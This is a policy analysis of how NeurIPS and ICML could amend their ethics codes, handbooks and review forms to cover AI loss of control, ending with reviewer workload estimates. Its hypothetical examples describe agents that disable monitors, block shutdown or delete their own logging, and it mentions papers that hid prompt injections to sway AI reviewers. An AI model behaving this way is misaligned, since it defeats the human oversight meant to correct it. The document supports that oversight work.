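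The worry about priorities is more justified where attention is scarce. Since 2021, authors have mostly repeated the examples NeurIPS gave them, so they would probably write less about fairness and privacy if dramatic new examples replaced the ones on those topics. Adding a short item and keeping the existing examples would avoid most of this problem. An example from an ordinary experiment, such as an agent that disables its monitor, would also help, because researchers worried about present-day harms have as much reason to care about it as those worried about extinction.

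## What would it take to amend the codes?

A small amendment could reach NeurIPS reviewers as early as 2027, because the organisers reissue the handbook and the review form every year. Changing the NeurIPS Code of Ethics itself would probably take longer, and NeurIPS hasn't made clear who has the authority to do it. ICML keeps its ethics guidance on a page that it reissues each year, so a new rule would be easier to add there but could also more easily be dropped in a later year.

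### Who can change the NeurIPS texts

Samy Bengio, Sasha Luccioni and Inioluwa Deborah Raji chaired the committee that led the work on the NeurIPS Code of Ethics. NeurIPS released a first draft in 2022, and that year's ethics review chairs invited people to an open discussion of the review process at the conference in November. When Bengio and colleagues announced the final text in April 2023, they wrote that "NeurIPS adopted" it but didn't name the body that had approved it.

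There seems to be no public record of comments on the draft, so we don't know whether anyone asked for it to include catastrophic risk. The closest available record is Luccioni and colleagues' summary of feedback on the 2022 ethics reviews. Reviewers wanted clearer instructions on flagging, better matching of papers to ethics reviewers, and "office hours" for questions. None of the points in the summary concerns mass deaths or loss of control.

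NeurIPS has published a procedure for amending its Code of Conduct but doesn't seem to have published one for its Code of Ethics. Under the *Code of Conduct Procedures*, an Ethics and Grievance Committee reviews the Code of Conduct every year and sends any changes to the board of directors for ratification. Anyone who takes part in the conference can suggest a change at any time. The board would probably have to approve changes to the Code of Ethics too, since it would be odd to require its approval for changes to the rules on harassment but not for changes to the rules on which research NeurIPS accepts.

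With no procedure for amending the Code of Ethics, nobody has a clear duty to reread it. NeurIPS (2026) lists organising committee chairs for ethics review, scientific integrity and accessibility, but none for the Code. Samy Bengio and colleagues promised to keep gathering feedback and to update the text "over the coming years", but set no date. Someone who wants an amendment would first have to find a sponsor, and the ethics review chairs are the obvious people to ask. In 2026 they included Stephanie Hyland of Microsoft Research and Emanuel Moss of Intel.

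The handbook is much easier to change. The current edition is version 2026.3, which suggests that the organisers have revised it more than once this year. It also contains a paragraph on penalties that the standalone copy of the Code lacks, so someone has added to the Code's text through the handbook. The organisers could add a sentence on loss of control the same way. But the paper checklist links to the standalone copy, so many authors would never see the new sentence.

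NeurIPS changed its 2026 handbook within four days of releasing it. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, the handbook came out on March 23 with a link to a US government tool for searching sanctions lists. The handbook's policy would have barred papers from researchers at any institution under US sanctions. China's largest federation for technology professionals began a boycott, and on March 27 NeurIPS reversed the policy and apologised, as Baptista reported for Reuters. NeurIPS blamed a miscommunication between its foundation and its lawyers, and said it had corrected the link and clarified the text.

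This shows that NeurIPS can rewrite its handbook mid-cycle, but it is a poor precedent for adding a new duty, because the organisers were undoing a mistake under heavy pressure and returning to a policy that most people had already accepted. The episode may make them more cautious about contentious additions. It also shows that the program chairs don't control every line of the handbook, since the foundation and its lawyers were involved in this change.

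### Who can change the ICML texts

ICML's program chairs appear to have wide powers over reviewing. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, that year's program chairs, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, announced several new policies under their own names. Under one policy, if a paper abuses the review process, ICML may reject every other paper by any of its authors. If the chairs can introduce a penalty that severe, they can presumably add an example to an ethics page.

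The board's role is less clear. It joined ICML's organisers in issuing *To Our Reviewers* (2025), a statement against harassment that followed an attack on OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews. ICML has also reported misconduct cases to the board. Both examples concern personal conduct, and ICML doesn't seem to have published a rule on who may change its research ethics guidance.

The best precedent for a substantive addition is ICML's passage on the EU AI Act. ICML's 2024 guidance didn't mention the Act, but ICML added the passage in 2025 and kept it for 2026, so a single annual revision was enough to introduce a new subject. However, the Act is binding law, so ICML's organisers could add the passage without deciding whether they agreed with the Act. They would have to defend a rule on loss of control on its merits.

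They could avoid some of that argument by adding a sentence to the existing passage. It could tell authors that the Act also places duties on developers of the most capable models, and that the EU's Code of Practice lists loss of control among the risks to manage. This would be accurate and would not commit ICML to a view on how likely the risk is. It would impose no new duties on university groups, but it would put the words "loss of control" on the page that ICML reviewers consult before they flag a paper.

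ICML has also added a rule and then strengthened it. On July 11, 2025, two days before that year's conference opened, ICML added a statement that hiding prompts in a paper to win a favourable review from a language model is scientific misconduct. The organisers had found a handful of accepted papers that did this. They left the papers in the programme because rejecting them so late seemed too harsh, but reported the authors to ICML's oversight committee and board. For 2026, prompt injection was among the offences that could lead ICML to reject all of an author's papers. ICML had not foreseen the problem, but it made prompt injection a serious offence in about half a year, mainly because the organisers had real cases to deal with.

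ICML made a smaller change during the 2026 cycle itself. A clarification dated February 1 explained how ICML would treat people who had registered as reviewers but turned out not to be obliged to review. Organisers evidently feel free to clarify instructions after a cycle has begun, but they can't fairly impose a new duty on authors who have already submitted.

Huang and colleagues have already released ICML's 2027 call for papers, with a deadline of January 22. ICML could still add an example to its instructions for reviewers and area chairs before they start work, but a new requirement for authors would more naturally start in 2028. NeurIPS has more time if it publishes its handbook in March again.

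### Four possible changes

Neither conference has published a full account of who decides what, so the following table relies partly on past practice.

| Change | Who would probably decide at NeurIPS | Who would probably decide at ICML |
|---|---|---|
| An example or a reading in the guidance | The program chairs and ethics review chairs | The program chairs |
| A new box on the review form | The program chairs and ethics review chairs | The program chairs |
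| A new clause in the code | The board, on a committee's advice | The program chairs, because ICML has no separate code |
| A refusal to accept certain research | The board, with the program chairs applying the rule | The program chairs, perhaps with the board |

#### An example or a reading

The easiest change would be to add an entry to the NeurIPS Code's reading list. NeurIPS already lists readings on dual use, synthetic media and data enrichment (the human work of labelling and preparing data), although the Code has no headings for them. It could add one on loss of control in the same way, without a new heading, perhaps the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The addition would change almost nothing for reviewers, who don't have to read anything on the list.

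Adding an example to NeurIPS's note to reviewers would do more. The note has two examples of clear ethical concerns, and the organisers could add a third: a paper that reports an agent disabling its monitoring but doesn't discuss why. A reviewer who saw such a paper could then take it straight to the area chair and cite the official example. Luccioni and colleagues report that people who worked on the 2022 reviews asked for this kind of help, suggesting a page of common questions with examples of how and when to use the flag.

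NeurIPS could also put the example in its guidelines for ethics reviewers. It intended the 2023 edition to give authors and reviewers a shared understanding of the Code, which is the right purpose. But the guidance is yearly, and new organisers may not keep the example. The 2023 edition also contained the "Governable AI" principle, which NeurIPS didn't repeat in its later documents.

Reviewers might also take the example too literally. If the example mentions monitoring, they may overlook an agent that copied itself to another machine and left its monitor running.

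The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) has guidance that depends less on examples. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* defines a substantial ethical issue as an increased risk of harm "outside the current norms" of the field. Ethics reviewers should describe each issue in terms of ACL's code, and they have a further instruction for cases where they can't. NeurIPS could adopt something similar for concerns that fit none of its headings. The norms test works well for an isolated experiment that is unusually reckless, but it works badly when a whole field becomes riskier together, because agents that run for a week without supervision are no longer outside the norms once they are common.

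#### A new box on the review form

A box on the review form reaches far more people than an example, because every NeurIPS reviewer has to go through the list of ethical concerns for every paper. In 2023 the organisers added a box to that list for failure to comply with the Code of Ethics. NeurIPS reported that reviewers used it for 53 main-track papers in its first year, which suggests that reviewers notice a new option. Some of those papers had other flags too, so they might have been flagged anyway. The box isn't on the 2026 form, so a new one might not be permanent either.

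NeurIPS could add a separate box for loss of control or reword an existing one, for example to "Safety and security, including loss of human oversight". Rewording seems the better first step, because it prompts reviewers just as well and doesn't require the organisers to set up a new category of expertise for what may be very few papers. ICML has no safety box to extend, so it would need a new category. Its reviewers can already raise the subject under "Other", but nothing there prompts them to.

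The change would fail if flagged papers went to reviewers who knew nothing about the subject. The organisers would have to ask for relevant expertise when they recruit ethics reviewers, and record it so that they could match reviewers to papers. Luccioni and colleagues thought more categories could improve this matching. They also reported a suggestion to make reviewers explain each flag in a text box. That would be particularly useful here, since "loss of human oversight" could mean anything from an agent that resisted shutdown to a minor gap in a monitoring dashboard.

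A checkbox also wouldn't lower the threshold for flagging a paper. As long as NeurIPS reserves ethics reviews for concerns that could justify rejection, a careful reviewer might agree that the new wording applies and still leave the box empty. The organisers would need to relax that instruction, at least for cases where the reviewer only wants a better discussion of the risk.

### The X-Risk Sheet

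Organisers who wanted authors to do more than tick a box could start from the "X-Risk Sheet" in an appendix to Hendrycks and Mazeika's *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. The sheet has 15 questions about a paper's effect on existential risks, meaning risks that could permanently limit humanity's potential. Authors answer seven in writing and tick a box for each of the other eight that applies.

| No. | Question, in brief | Answer | What it is for |
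|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How is the work meant to reduce existential risk from advanced AI? | Written | Makes authors state their case and anticipate objections |
| 2 | Which hazards or failures does it affect directly? | Written | Covers dangers such as power-seeking, or AI systems that spread copies of themselves |
| 3 | Which contributing factors does it affect indirectly? | Written | Covers factors such as monitoring tools, safety culture and competition |
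| 4 | In what future scenario could it prevent sudden, large-scale loss of life? | Written | Separates useful work from work that could prevent a catastrophe |
| 5 | Are the results fragile, for example because they rest on strong assumptions? | Tick | Fragile results are less likely to influence real systems |
| 6 | Is it implausible that any practical system could do this task much better than humans? | Tick | Tests whether future human-level AI would make the work obsolete |
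| 7 | Does the approach depend heavily on human experts or human reliability? | Tick | People make mistakes, so such approaches may fail |
| 8 | Does it trade off strongly against capability or economic value? | Tick | Companies may not adopt costly methods unless regulators make them |
| 9 | How does it improve safety more than general capabilities? | Written | Tests whether the work is good for safety on balance |
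| 10 | How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | Written | Makes authors argue against themselves |
| 11 | Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually study? | Tick | A sign that it also makes AI more powerful |
| 12 | Does it help with general goals such as optimisation, planning or recursive self-improvement? | Tick | Another sign of the same thing |
| 13 | Does general intelligence or education strongly predict the ability in humans? | Tick | Such abilities may amount to general capability |
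| 14 | Does it improve safety by way of improving capabilities? | Tick | Suggests that the gain in safety has a large side effect |
| 15 | What else needs clarifying? | Written | Lets authors explain their ticks and their doubts |

Hendrycks and Mazeika designed the sheet for safety papers, and its first question is written for authors who are already trying to reduce the risk. They were concerned that work presented as safety research can make AI more powerful as a side effect. A method that makes a model more truthful but also much more capable may not make people safer overall. Questions 9 to 14 are meant to expose such cases, so the sheet serves to check safety researchers' work as well as to help them explain it.

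The appendix has five completed examples, two of them for papers that Hendrycks and Mazeika helped write. The most useful is on adversarial training, which makes a model harder to fool by training it on deliberately misleading inputs. According to the answers, the method lowers ordinary accuracy and raises training costs considerably, so the box about competitive pressure is ticked. The sheet for a paper on power-seeking has "N/A" under question 10, where authors are supposed to argue against themselves. Ordinary authors under deadline would probably find nothing to write there more often than the questionnaire's designers did.

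*Forecasting Future World Events with Neural Networks* (2022) also uses the sheet, arguing that better forecasts could improve institutions' decisions, which would lower the risk of conflict and so slow the development of AI weapons. Each step is plausible, but with this many steps, almost any useful research could be said to reduce existential risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika also co-wrote that paper, so it isn't evidence that the idea has spread.

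In its current form, the sheet would be a poor addition to the checklist. Someone who has invented a faster optimiser could honestly answer question 1 only with "it isn't". Question 12 lists classification, efficiency, reasoning and supervised learning among its general goals, so most NeurIPS authors would have to tick it, and reviewers would learn little from a tick.

Question 10 is the one worth borrowing, in a narrower form. A conference could ask authors how their work might make AI systems harder to monitor, correct or stop. The question would be about something they have studied, and they could answer it in a sentence or two.

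### A new clause in the Code

Unlike an example or a box, a clause would give reviewers a text that a paper might violate. It would also help ICML reviewers, whose guidance points to the NeurIPS Code.

The following draft is an illustration only. Neither conference has proposed it.

> **Illustrative clause on human oversight.** Researchers should consider whether their method could make it harder for the people responsible for an AI system to monitor, correct or stop it. If a system evaded monitoring, correction or shutdown during the research, they should report what happened. They need not discuss risks that arise only because a method makes AI systems more capable in general.

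The first sentence, like most of the Code, is a request to consider something, while the second is a request for a fact that a reviewer can check against the experiments. Both apply even if nobody has been hurt and the system isn't in public use, so they cover early warning signs that the Code's safety and security headings can miss. The third sentence serves the same purpose as the existing exemptions for general-purpose methods, but it doesn't mention speculation, so authors couldn't leave out an observed incident by calling its consequences speculative.

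Suppose a paper presents an algorithm that trains any neural network 20% faster. Somebody could use it to train a dangerous agent sooner, but only because it makes AI development more efficient in general. The authors can leave this risk out, and a reviewer would be wrong to flag the paper for omitting it. But if one of their test agents had blocked a shutdown command, the authors would have to report it, because the exemption covers only the discussion of general risks.

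Suppose a paper presents an agent that rewrites its own code after each task to improve its score. The people who approved the first version haven't examined the later ones, and the agent may be able to edit the code that records its actions. The method clearly could make the system harder to monitor and correct. The authors should consider this, and a good paper would explain which files the agent could change, whether it could interfere with the stop command, and whether they could restore an earlier version. If the agent deleted its own logging code in three of 200 runs, they should report that too, even if it did so only because logging was slow.

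The second paper's method changes what overseers have to check, so describing self-modification as just another way of making agents more capable is a weak defense. That defense would be stronger for the training method that lets agents work for days without human input. Longer runs are a general improvement in capability, but they also give people fewer chances to notice a problem. A reviewer and an author could reasonably disagree about the paper on this training method, so the handbook would need to include it as a worked example.

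Another problem is that the draft's first sentence could cover any new type of model whose reasoning is harder for people to follow, which would include a lot of ordinary research on model design. It is clear who "the people responsible" are when a company runs its own system, but much less clear after someone publishes a model's weights, since nobody can then recall every copy. The draft addresses this only by referring to a method rather than a release, and NeurIPS might prefer to address publication directly. The draft also leaves out gradual loss of control, in which people willingly hand over more and more decisions.

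The draft also doesn't mention mass deaths. The safety heading in the NeurIPS code already covers them, and adding a few words such as "on any scale" would make that clear. The ICML code has no such heading, so it would need a separate sentence about them.

If the clause failed, it would most likely be because authors had learned a stock reply, such as "our method does not affect human oversight". It would be worse if teams stopped looking for incidents so that they had none to report. Reviewers could counter both by asking authors how they had checked. The clause would also have little effect if NeurIPS changed only the standalone Code, because most authors work from the checklist. The organisers would have to add a matching question or example to the checklist too.

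### A refusal modelled on the weapons clause

The hardest change would be to refuse some research outright. NeurIPS doesn't accept work whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it could also refuse work whose primary goal is to help AI systems evade the people responsible for them. A reviewer could mark such a paper as a clear major concern without asking for an ethics review, and the program chairs could reject it however good the science was.

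This rule would miss nearly all research that might contribute to loss of control, because hardly anyone sets out to build a system that nobody can stop. The self-modifying agent, for example, would pass because its inventors want higher scores and any loss of oversight is a side effect.

The rule would often apply to the wrong papers. A team might train a model to evade a monitor to find the monitor's weaknesses, and a hostile reader could describe evasion as the paper's primary goal. The rule could also cover systems that ought to resist interference. A pacemaker shouldn't shut down on a stranger's command, and a technique that stops criminals from removing a model's safeguards necessarily makes the model harder to modify. NeurIPS could exempt defensive research, but then almost every author would describe their work as defensive.

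A refusal would also go against the organisers' stated purpose for ethics review. After the 2022 reviews, Luccioni and colleagues argued for norms that "guide and educate" authors about potential harms and dual uses, rather than penalties for important technical work. The best argument for a refusal is that it would state a norm clearly even if NeurIPS almost never used it, as the weapons clause arguably does. But a weapons researcher usually knows what the weapon is for, whereas researchers may honestly disagree about whether a method weakens human control. The program chairs would have to settle those disagreements in a few weeks, and authors could still publish a refused paper online.

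### How much work would it add?

The main practical cost is ethics reviewers' time. The number of extra reviewers a conference would need is roughly

extra reviewers = submissions × added flag rate × reviews per paper ÷ papers per reviewer

The first number comes from official counts. NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025) gives 21,575 submissions for that year, up from 9,467 in 2020. ICML (2026) counted 24,661 main-track submissions this year. NeurIPS limits ethics reviewers to five papers each, and the estimate applies that limit to ICML too. It also assumes that each paper gets two ethics reviews, which is ICML's current practice and was NeurIPS's in 2021.

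Nobody knows how many papers reviewers would flag for loss of control, so the table uses three guesses for the added flag rate. It assumes that none of the papers flagged for loss of control would otherwise have been flagged.

| Added flag rate | Extra papers at NeurIPS | Extra reviewers at NeurIPS | Extra papers at ICML | Extra reviewers at ICML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 108 | 44 | 123 | 50 |
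| 1% | 216 | 87 | 247 | 99 |
| 3% | 647 | 259 | 740 | 296 |

A rate of 3% is probably too high, since NeurIPS reviewers flagged only 3.2% of main-track papers in 2023 for ethical concerns of any kind. One percent seems reasonable for planning. The ICML numbers are upper estimates because area chairs there can handle flags themselves, so many flagged papers would never reach an ethics reviewer.

NeurIPS may have little spare capacity to provide the 87 extra people. In 2024, reviewers flagged 5.48% of submissions. At that rate, 21,575 papers would produce about 1,180 flagged papers and need about 473 ethics reviewers with a full load of five each, even with no extra papers flagged. NeurIPS had 377 ethics reviewers in 2024 and 396 the year before. At the lower 2023 rate for the main track, about 276 reviewers would be enough. Whether the conference could absorb the extra work therefore depends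 mostly on how often reviewers flag papers for other reasons.

Finding extra reviewers with the right expertise would be harder than finding enough of them. The reviewers would need to know something about how AI agents evade oversight, and they would have only about two weeks to do most of the work. When NeurIPS asked in 2023 for people to write emergency ethics reviews on any subject, 76 volunteered.

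Authors would spend time on a new clause too. If every team submitting to NeurIPS spent ten minutes on it, the total would be about 3,600 hours. Most teams would spend that time confirming that they were exempt.

The organisers could cut ethics reviewers' workload considerably by letting area chairs handle simple cases, as ICML does. If a paper reports that an agent disabled its monitor and lacks only an explanation, the area chair can ask the authors for one. Ethics reviewers would then see only the papers where the area chair couldn't tell how serious the incident was. The organisers could also try the wording on one subject area first, such as papers on AI agents, and count the flags before extending it to all of the roughly 20,000 submissions.
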